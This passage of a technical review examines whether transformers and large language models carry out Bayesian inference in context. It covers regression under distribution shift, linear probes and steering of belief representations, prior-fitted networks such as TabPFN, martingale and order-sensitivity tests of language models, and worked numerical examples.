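Regression is a clean test of improbable prompts because the Bayes predictor's behaviour is easy to work out. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on noise-free linear regression with 20 weights, drawing the weights and inputs from standard normal distributions. They then multiplied either the weights or the inputs by a constant and measured the squared error, divided by 20, after 40 examples.

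| Factor | Error with scaled weights | Error with scaled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

The Bayes predictor would have no error in any of these cases, since 20 independent noise-free examples determine the weights at any scale. Noisy data would not change the basic point about inputs. The posterior probability of a weight vector w is proportional to

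P(w) × P(y₁ | x₁, w) × P(y₂ | x₂, w) × …,

and the distribution of the inputs does not appear in it, because the inputs are independent of w. A Bayes predictor therefore goes on using the same formula when the inputs shift. The transformer's errors on scaled inputs are failures to follow that formula, and one can't blame them on the prior.

Such failures have almost no effect on the training loss, because random sampling will practically never produce inputs this large. The squares of the 800 numbers in 40 inputs add up to about 800 in training and about 7,200 after tripling.

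A network can come to depend on the scale of its inputs, as one layer of linear attention does. In the earlier problem with one noisy example, the best such layer estimates the weight as xy/4, and the factor 1/4 is right only for inputs of variance 1. If the inputs are three times as large, the layer's mean squared error rises from 0.75 to 12.25, while the Bayes predictor's falls from 0.656 to 0.326 because larger inputs reveal more about the weight. Zhang and colleagues define the training problem over whole prompts, including the inputs, so if a network cannot represent the Bayes predictor exactly, training will fit its approximation to the training inputs.

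Garg and colleagues consider their transformer fairly robust, and it was robust to milder changes. When they fixed the sign of each coordinate in the example inputs but not in the new input, its error after 40 examples was 0.004. It did worse on inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others, where it matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving. Larger networks often did much better on such unfamiliar inputs, even when their error on ordinary prompts hardly changed. So two networks with almost the same gap to Bayes can behave very differently outside the training distribution.

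In one test, Garg and colleagues added noise to the example values, although the transformer had trained only on noise-free data. With more than 20 noisy examples, no linear function fits all the values, so the prompt has zero probability under the training prior. The transformer performed about as well as least squares except near 20 examples, where both had a similar peak in error. The Bayes predictor approaches least squares as the assumed noise shrinks to zero, so behaving like least squares was a sensible way to extend the learned rule, but the training loss did not require it.

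### Reading beliefs from activations

A network can output exact posterior predictives without representing a posterior. In the coin example, it needs only running totals of heads and tails. A flexible decoder could still recover the posterior from those totals, which is a problem for the simulation test of Mikulik and colleagues. Researchers therefore often require that a fitted linear function of the network's activations, called a linear probe, give the posterior.

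In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief vectors in transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models. (The residual stream is the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.) Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief consists of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that sum to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The beliefs from all possible sequences form a fractal in that triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the exact beliefs, and its output closely reproduced the fractal.

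The pattern emerged gradually during training, so the untrained architecture did not already supply it. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the map send every point to the centre of the triangle, which shows that linear regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

A second source tests whether the network represents more than its next forecast. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. An observer who knows which random bit comes next forecasts 1/2 for either one, but has different beliefs about the later bits in each case. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the network's representations with distances between the exact beliefs and found an R² of 0.95, versus only 0.31 for distances between next-symbol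 forecasts. The final layer did not contain all the beliefs, which makes sense because it only has to produce the next forecast. The map from activations to beliefs therefore had to combine activations from every layer.

Later studies extended this work. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 papers by Piotrowski and colleagues and by Riechers and colleagues as part of the evidence that recurrent networks and transformers represent beliefs linearly. They also trained transformers on sequences from two or more interacting sources, where each source's output affects the others. The exact belief then splits into one part for each source. With two sources, a linear probe recovered both parts with an R² of at least 0.992.

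Their results also show why untrained networks are an essential control. With the roles of the two sources swapped, a probe of the untrained network reached an R² of at least 0.83. Training raised this to 0.998, greatly reducing the remaining error, but the untrained score alone could have been mistaken for evidence of learned inference. The sequences had only eight symbols, so even random weights can preserve much of the relevant information.

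One result does not depend on a probe. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one source's outputs from the network, the exact belief no longer split into parts, and the number of dimensions needed to account for 95 per cent of its variation rose from 8 to about 22. In transformers, the corresponding number rose in all ten comparisons, from an average of 16 to about 27.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found that the ridge regression that best matched their transformer's outputs was always the Bayes-optimal one, even as they varied the noise and the spread of the weights. They then searched a transformer's activations for two quantities that a regression algorithm might compute as intermediate steps: the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its target value, and the least-squares estimate of the weights. Small nonlinear probes recovered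 both quantities more accurately than linear probes did. The sum became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, as one would expect if the network computes the weights from the sum.

A nonlinear probe might do the calculation itself, but the same kind of probe failed on the input layer, where all the data are available. In another control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on tasks that all had the same weights, so it had nothing to infer from the context, and probes recovered the sum much less well. These are good controls, but a weight estimate is at most the mean of a posterior and leaves out its spread, which a network trained on squared error never has to output.

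### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but later layers may not use it. One can test whether they do by changing the activations so that the probe decodes a different belief, then checking whether the forecast changes to match.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) compared an ordinary least-squares probe with a ridge probe, which penalises large weights, on the Mess3 network from Shai and colleagues.

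| Probe | Squared error in reading the belief | Squared error of the forecast after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 |

The ordinary probe was about 40 times as accurate at reading the beliefs, but steering with it barely changed the network's output. About 92 per cent of the probe's squared weight was on a single direction in which the activations hardly vary.

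The cause is a known weakness of least squares. The probe's weight on each principal direction of the activations is

covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty).

Suppose a probe reads two directions, one with variance 5 and covariance 1 with the target, the other with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the first gets a weight of 0.2 and the second, which is nearly constant, gets a weight of 10. A penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.196 and 0.01. When a probe has a very large weight on a direction, a tiny change in the activations along it can alter the probe's output while barely affecting the rest of the network.

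Cross-validation does not catch this problem. On held-out sequences, the ordinary probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe, yet it could not steer the network. A near-perfect fractal is therefore weaker evidence of what the network actually computes. The ridge probe is evidence on the other side, because steering with it changed the forecasts mostly as the exact beliefs predict, even though its picture of the fractal was visibly distorted. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by how well steering worked, which favours the ridge probe. But a separate method that searched directly for directions that steer the network found a plane within 29 degrees of the ridge probe's and almost perpendicular to the ordinary probe's.

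Ehrlich and colleagues solved the same problem differently. They fitted a map from beliefs to activations, rather than from activations to beliefs, and used it to replace the belief about one source with a belief from another sequence. For their main pair of sources, this moved the forecast about 98 per cent of the way to the Bayes forecast for the altered belief. Partial replacements produced the appropriate intermediate forecasts. The new belief about one source and the old belief about the other need not occur together in any real sequence, so the network was probably not retrieving a stored answer.

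The method sometimes failed in pairs that included one two-state source, whose outputs do not always reveal its next state. Some replacements moved the forecast only 69 to 90 per cent of the way to its target, and one left it 41 per cent further away, in KL divergence, than making no replacement. Ehrlich and colleagues have no explanation for this, although they report that training brought their networks close to the Bayes-optimal loss.

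*Markovian Circuit Tracing*, a 2026 paper on such tests, points out that the correct forecast after an intervention depends on which moment the altered belief refers to. In the earlier source, two coins swap with probability 0.1. If an intervention sets the belief encoded in the network to certainty that the current coin has bias 0.8, the network should forecast heads with probability 0.8 for the current flip but 0.74 for the next one, because the coins may swap in between.

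Even the successful interventions do not show that the network reached its forecast by updating a belief, because they changed the final layer and checked only the next forecast. In Mess3, the Bayes forecast for each symbol is 0.114 + 0.659b, where b is the belief in the corresponding hidden state, so belief and forecast contain the same information. Any network that forecasts well must have directions in its final layer that control the forecast, and in Mess3 those directions would also appear to represent belief.

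An experiment on the source with two random bits could distinguish these two possibilities. The experimenter would change a belief encoded in the network that does not affect the next forecast, then check whether later forecasts change as Bayes' rule requires. A recurrent network would suit this test better than a transformer, because a transformer can attend to the original symbols and recompute the altered belief.

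## Networks without an exact solution to check against: prior-fitted networks and language models

Many priors are easy to simulate even though nobody can compute their posterior predictives exactly. Suppose each task is a small neural network with random weights. A computer can quickly draw the weights, choose some inputs and calculate the outputs, but the best forecast is an average over all possible weights, which has no formula. A prior-fitted network is meta-trained on simulated datasets of this kind. Given a new dataset, it outputs an approximate posterior predictive in a single pass.

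*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-fitted networks. Training repeatedly draws a dataset from the prior, hides some of the values and reduces the network's log loss on the hidden ones. This requires only the ability to sample from the prior. The usual alternatives are Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior by a long random walk, and variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. The first needs the posterior density up to a constant factor, and the second needs the joint density of task and data. However, the proof by Müller and colleagues that a prior-fitted network's forecasts are exact depends on realisability and convergence.

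Their transformer has no position encodings, so reordering the examples doesn't change its forecasts. For real-valued outcomes, it divides the range into buckets that are equally probable under the prior and outputs a probability for each. Finer buckets can approximate any well-behaved density, but a fixed set limits how sharp a forecast can be, because probability is spread evenly within each bucket. If the exact forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01, centred in a bucket of width 0.05, the best bucketed forecast has a loss 0.38 bits higher than the exact one. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference is about 0.06 bits.

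### Ranking approximations without the exact answer

Müller and colleagues began with Gaussian processes whose kernel was fixed, so they could compute the exact posterior predictive. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones. On datasets of up to 2,000 examples, its log loss was close to the optimum and moved closer as the network trained on more simulated datasets. Kang and colleagues, who constructed weights for this task, also compared a prior-fitted network with a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento. The two agreed closely except in places with no observations nearby.

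In a second experiment, the smoothness and scale of the functions were also random, so the posterior predictive no longer had a formula. Log loss can still rank approximations, because each method's expected loss is the unknown Bayes loss plus a gap, and the Bayes loss cancels when one method's loss is subtracted from another's. If one method's expected loss is 1.20 bits and another's is 1.25, the first is 0.05 bits closer to the exact answer on average, although both may be far from it.

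By this measure, the prior-fitted network came closer than two standard methods: selecting the single best-fitting set of kernel parameters, and NUTS, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The network was more than 200 times as fast as the first and at least 1,000 times as fast as NUTS.

The third experiment used Bayesian neural networks, where each task is a network with random weights, as in the opening example. Müller and colleagues tested a small network with three inputs and five hidden units per layer, and a larger one with eight inputs and 64 hidden units per layer. The prior-fitted network reached the same loss in about a thousandth of the time of variational inference and a ten-thousandth of the time of NUTS. These figures count the time spent on each new dataset and exclude the training beforehand. The prior-fitted network did better than sampling at the running times tested, but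 the comparison doesn't show how far its predictions remained from the Bayes-optimal ones.

### From forecasts to full posteriors

The best-known prior-fitted networks are the TabPFN models, which Hollmann and colleagues developed for ordinary data tables. Kang and colleagues report that TabPFNv2, which has 12 layers, remains highly competitive on tables of up to 10,000 examples, even though it was trained on simulated tables of at most 2,048. Its successors, TabPFN-2.5 (2025) and TabPFN-3 (2026), have 18 or 24 layers and are markedly more accurate. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra depth. That would fit their construction, in which each layer carries out one more step of an iterative calculation. But simulated training data that resemble real tables more closely would also raise accuracy, and we can't separate the two causes using benchmark scores alone.

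*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) trains transformers to produce the posterior over a statistical model's parameters. This is possible because simulation supplies the true parameters of every dataset, and the log-loss identity holds for parameters as it does for observations. Producing the full posterior is a stricter test than forecasting. For example, if two parameters affect the data only through their sum, forecasting requires only the posterior of the sum, but the full posterior also covers how the sum might divide between them.

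The transformer had mixed results against five standard approximations. In one scenario, it had the lowest error on all three measures in one set of tests, but two variational methods based on normal distributions beat it on all three in the other set.

### Accuracy and calibration on real data

Müller and colleagues also tested two prior-fitted networks on about 20 real classification tables, with 30 labelled examples at a time. The network trained on data from random neural networks of many shapes had the best average rank of eight methods, 2.8. The network trained on data from Gaussian processes had an average rank of 3.8, behind XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, at 3.4. Both networks were trained by the same procedure, so the difference between them probably reflects how well each prior suits real tables more than how closely each network matches its own Bayes predictor.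 Müller and colleagues had also tuned the neural-network prior on six other real datasets.

A network can score better on real data because it fails to match the Bayes predictor. Suppose the prior contains only coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and the real coin has a bias of 0.7. The Bayes predictor converges to a forecast of 0.8, which loses an average of 0.922 bits per flip. A badly trained network that happened to forecast 0.7 would lose 0.881 bits.

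Calibration is more closely connected to Bayes-optimality. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70 per cent probability happen 70 per cent of the time. The Bayes predictor is calibrated on average over its prior, so a network that is miscalibrated on data simulated from that prior can't be Bayes-optimal. But a calibrated network isn't necessarily Bayes-optimal. If the two kinds of coin are equally common, a network that always forecasts 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, even though it makes no use of the flips.

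On the real tables, the network trained on random neural networks had a calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.067 for the one trained on Gaussian processes and 0.066 for XGBoost. On real data, though, a miscalibrated forecast may come from the wrong prior, poor inference, or both.

### Language models as inference over concepts

For a language model, even the prior is unknown. Its training text doesn't come from a specified distribution of tasks, so there is no exact forecast to compare with the model's.

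Xie and colleagues (2022) nevertheless proposed a Bayesian account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as a topic or format, and that each concept has its own hidden Markov model, which generates the text. Predicting the next word well then requires inferring the concept from the words so far. A prompt of worked examples also contains evidence about a shared concept, and an ideal predictor averages over concepts as it would over families of sources.

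A prompt of this kind, however, strings together separate examples, and the joins between them would be improbable in the training text. Xie and colleagues therefore need the concepts to be distinguishable, meaning that each example must favour the right concept by more than the joins can favour a wrong one. If an example favours the right concept by 2 bits on average and a join can favour a wrong one by at most 0.5 bits, ten examples multiply the odds of the right concept by about 2¹⁵ ≈ 33,000 or more.

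The theorem describes an ideal predictor, so it assumes realisability and convergence. Experiments on synthetic text supported it, but *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper, points out that it does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) raises a related problem with the controlled experiments. They train and test a network on the same kind of task sequence, whereas ordinary text does not consist of worked examples from a fixed family of tasks.

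### A test that needs no prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found a way to test language models without knowing their prior, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They use exchangeable data, which means data whose order carries no information, such as flips of a single coin. If order is irrelevant, then given the same context, the next flip and the tenth flip from now have the same probability of being heads. A Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data must therefore satisfy

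P(next observation is x | c) = P(k-th observation from now is x | c), for every k.

Samples that a model generates itself contain no new information, so they should not change its forecast on average. This is the martingale property. To test it, one has the model continue a sequence with its own samples many times and checks whether its average forecast drifts.

For the coin with a uniform prior, the Bayes forecast of heads after three heads and one tail is 2/3. If the predictor samples the next flip from this forecast and adds it to the data, the forecast rises to 5/7 after a head and falls to 4/7 after a tail. The average is (2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 2/3, the same as before. An overconfident predictor that squares the Bayes odds starts at 0.8, moves to 0.862 after a head or 0.64 after a tail, and averages 0.818. Its forecast of heads rises on average, even though its own samples carry no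 new information about the coin.

Falck and colleagues applied this test to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They compared each model's drift with the drift that chance alone would produce in a Bayesian reference model.

When the prompt contained 50 coin flips and the models generated 25 more, most models passed, although GPT-4 failed for coins with biases 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. On numbers from a normal distribution, all the models in the main test except GPT-3.5 drifted clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simulated medical task, written in words, in which each patient either had or lacked a symptom and a disease.

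Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as the prompt grows. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian predictor, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few examples. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Even a good approximation might drift somewhat over long continuations because, as Falck and colleagues note, small chances of a slip accumulate. With a 1 per cent chance per step, the probability of at least one slip is 22 per cent over 25 steps and 63 per cent over 100. The researchers therefore rely mainly on short continuations and remove outliers.

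They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in these models is Bayesian. This conclusion follows only if the model ought to treat the prompt as exchangeable, meaning that the order of its items doesn't affect their joint probability. In ordinary text, order nearly always matters, and a Bayes predictor for such text would give some weight to sources that change.

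For the earlier source with two coins that swap with probability 0.1, for example, the exact forecast after one head is 0.644 for the next flip but 0.615 for the one after that, because the coins have had another chance to swap. An exact Bayesian with this prior would therefore fail the martingale test. *Position* (2026), which argues for Bayesian control of systems of AI agents, similarly attributes departures from Bayes partly to mixed training data and prompt design. The models' failures on this test are good evidence that they do not treat a list of coin flips as a statistician would, but weaker evidence that they are far from the Bayes predictor for their own training text.

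This objection does not apply to prior-fitted networks, because their training data are exchangeable and their prior is known. *Position* (2025), an essay in favour of such networks, reports a first check in which the average spread of their forecasts shrank slightly over the first few self-generated samples and then remained stable. The initial shrinkage violates the martingale property, so ignoring the order of the examples in the context is not enough to guarantee coherent forecasts.

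### Coins, forgetting and overshooting

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave open models, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, descriptions of coin flips and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to "heads" and "tails". Before seeing any flips, every model assigned heads the higher probability. Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the bias. As few as three flips improved the forecasts considerably, but even after 100 the forecasts did not fully match the coin's bias.

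Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviation to poor priors rather than faulty updating. But a poor prior should matter less as flips accumulate. Suppose a predictor starts with a 0.7 probability of heads, and this prior counts for as much as ten flips. After 100 flips with 20 heads, its forecast is 27/110 = 0.245, close to the observed frequency of 0.2. A Beta prior with the same mean would have to count for as much as 100 flips to keep the forecast at 0.45.

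Their own measurements also indicate faulty updating. They fitted a rule that multiplies the running totals of heads and tails by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip. Exact Bayesian updating for a single coin has γ = 1. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral. Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning had a value of 0.88, so all past flips together never count for more than about 8.4 flips. With γ = 0.31, the latest flip eventually has 69 per cent of the weight.

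The coin's bias in this experiment dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through, so some forgetting would be sensible for a predictor whose prior allows for changes. But only a prior in which the bias changes at almost every flip would justify the lowest values.

The martingale test can't detect this kind of forgetting. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the totals are 3 for heads and 1 for tails, so the forecast is 0.75. A self-generated head moves the forecast to 2.5/3 = 0.833, and a self-generated tail moves it to 1.5/3 = 0.5. The average is 0.75 × 0.833 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as the original forecast. The predictor passes the test at any value of γ, even though it depends heavily on the order of the flips and never settles on the coin's bias.

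Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *BayesBench*, which tests Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models received 100 coin flips one at a time and forecast the next flip after each. Small models' forecasts often stayed too close to 1/2. Larger models distinguished the coins more clearly but often overshot, moving towards 0 or 1 when the Bayes forecast was still moderate. Presenting all the flips at once noticeably changed the small models' forecasts, although it would not change a Bayesian's.

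In a second task, the models inferred which of four types of user had produced a series of film ratings and predicted that user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions did not reliably improve. Some gap between the models and the Bayesian reference was inevitable, because the prompt gave only each type's average rating for each film, while the reference used the full distribution of ratings.

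### The cost of depending on order

Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, the same eight labelled news items in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied with the order. A Bayesian who considers the order of the examples irrelevant would give the same probabilities each time.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply to such findings in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that order sensitivity rules out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data, but argue that what matters is how much log loss it costs. If B is the Bayes forecast, Q the model's forecast for one ordering and Q̄ its average over orderings, then

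average D(B ‖ Q) = D(B ‖ Q̄) + J.

The term J is never negative, and it is the part of the average gap that comes from using one ordering instead of averaging over all of them. Suppose the Bayes forecast is 0.667 and a model outputs 0.70 for half of the orderings and 0.633 for the other half. Its average forecast is exact, so its whole gap comes from J, which is only 0.0036 bits. Large differences between orderings raise the average gap, which limits how inconsistent a good predictor can be.

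The researchers measured the gap for two Qwen 2.5 models after 256 random binary symbols and found 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. These figures include the effect of mixing 1 per cent of a uniform forecast into the models' predictions, which the researchers did to prevent infinite losses. The gaps are small in absolute terms, but the Bayes predictor's own regret after 256 symbols is only about 0.003 bits. Unless the mixing accounts for most of the gap, the models were losing several times as much through imperfect inference as through not knowing the source.

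On regression problems written out as numbers, the smaller model's gap for the next digit was 0.131 bits after 100 examples with one input variable and 0.318 bits with two.

Chlon and colleagues attribute the dependence on order to position encodings, based on experiments that changed the positions in trained models and on a network they trained from scratch. Consistent with this, Müller and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out position encodings. Position encodings explain the order effects, but not why some models overshoot or start out biased towards heads.

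### Language models on the involution task

Dalal and colleagues tested five commercial language models on telling involutions from arbitrary bijections, a task that a small transformer had learned almost perfectly. In the prompt, they told the models that f was a bijection on the numbers 0 to 15, listed up to seven input-output pairs and asked for the next output, without mentioning involutions.

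| Model | Entropy error (bits) | Error in the probability of an involution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Small transformer trained on the task | 0.011 | 0.004 |

All five language models became more certain as the evidence grew, and their implied probabilities of an involution moved in the right direction. Dalal and colleagues warn that the small transformer was tested under different conditions, which limits the comparison. They tested it on its own training distribution and could read its full output, whereas they tested the language models on an unfamiliar task and used either the five most probable outputs or 20 samples per forecast.

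Sampling alone can account for errors of this size. After two unrelated pairs, when the next input is an earlier output, the exact forecast gives one output a probability of 0.58 and spreads the rest over 13 others, for an entropy of 2.53 bits. Estimated from 20 samples, that entropy would average about 2.02 bits, because 20 samples miss many of the improbable outputs, so a perfect Bayesian predictor would appear to be off by half a bit. The bias is smaller once the evidence points strongly to one output, but it affects the results for Claude and Gemini, which Dalal and colleagues could only sample. Claude had the lowest entropy error but the largest error in the probability of an involution, so the first column is a poor guide to which model came closest to Bayes.

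The second column depends on the prior. The exact solution gives involutions a prior probability of 1/2, but nothing in the prompt suggests this. If a model instead gave them a prior probability of 1/1000, evidence favouring an involution by 17 to 1 would raise the probability to only 0.017, compared with 0.945 for the exact solution. The model's error would be 0.93 even though it had updated correctly on the evidence.

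Reasoning step by step did not help. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave the right output 6 to 9 per cent of the time when asked to think before answering, close to the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing among 16 numbers. GPT-4o's direct forecasts were right 21 per cent of the time, and they assigned the correct output a probability of 98.7 per cent where the evidence was strong. This comparison used one prompt template and few samples, but it suggests that a model's forecasts can reflect evidence that its stated answers do not.

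*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports a similar split in newer open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 3. The models were given numbered inputs with binary labels that usually followed a threshold rule, and could pay to switch to a predictor that also allowed for intervals. When the labels began to suggest an interval, the models' own label forecasts moved in that direction, but their decisions about switching stayed the same, even where switching was optimal under the exact solution. When the prompt stated the expected gain from switching, the three models that were allowed to reason at greater length weighed it correctly against the price and the number of rounds left. With only the labels to work from, just one of the three finished its reasoning, and it still failed to estimate the gain.

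All the language models in these studies are older or much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to how accurate current models would be.
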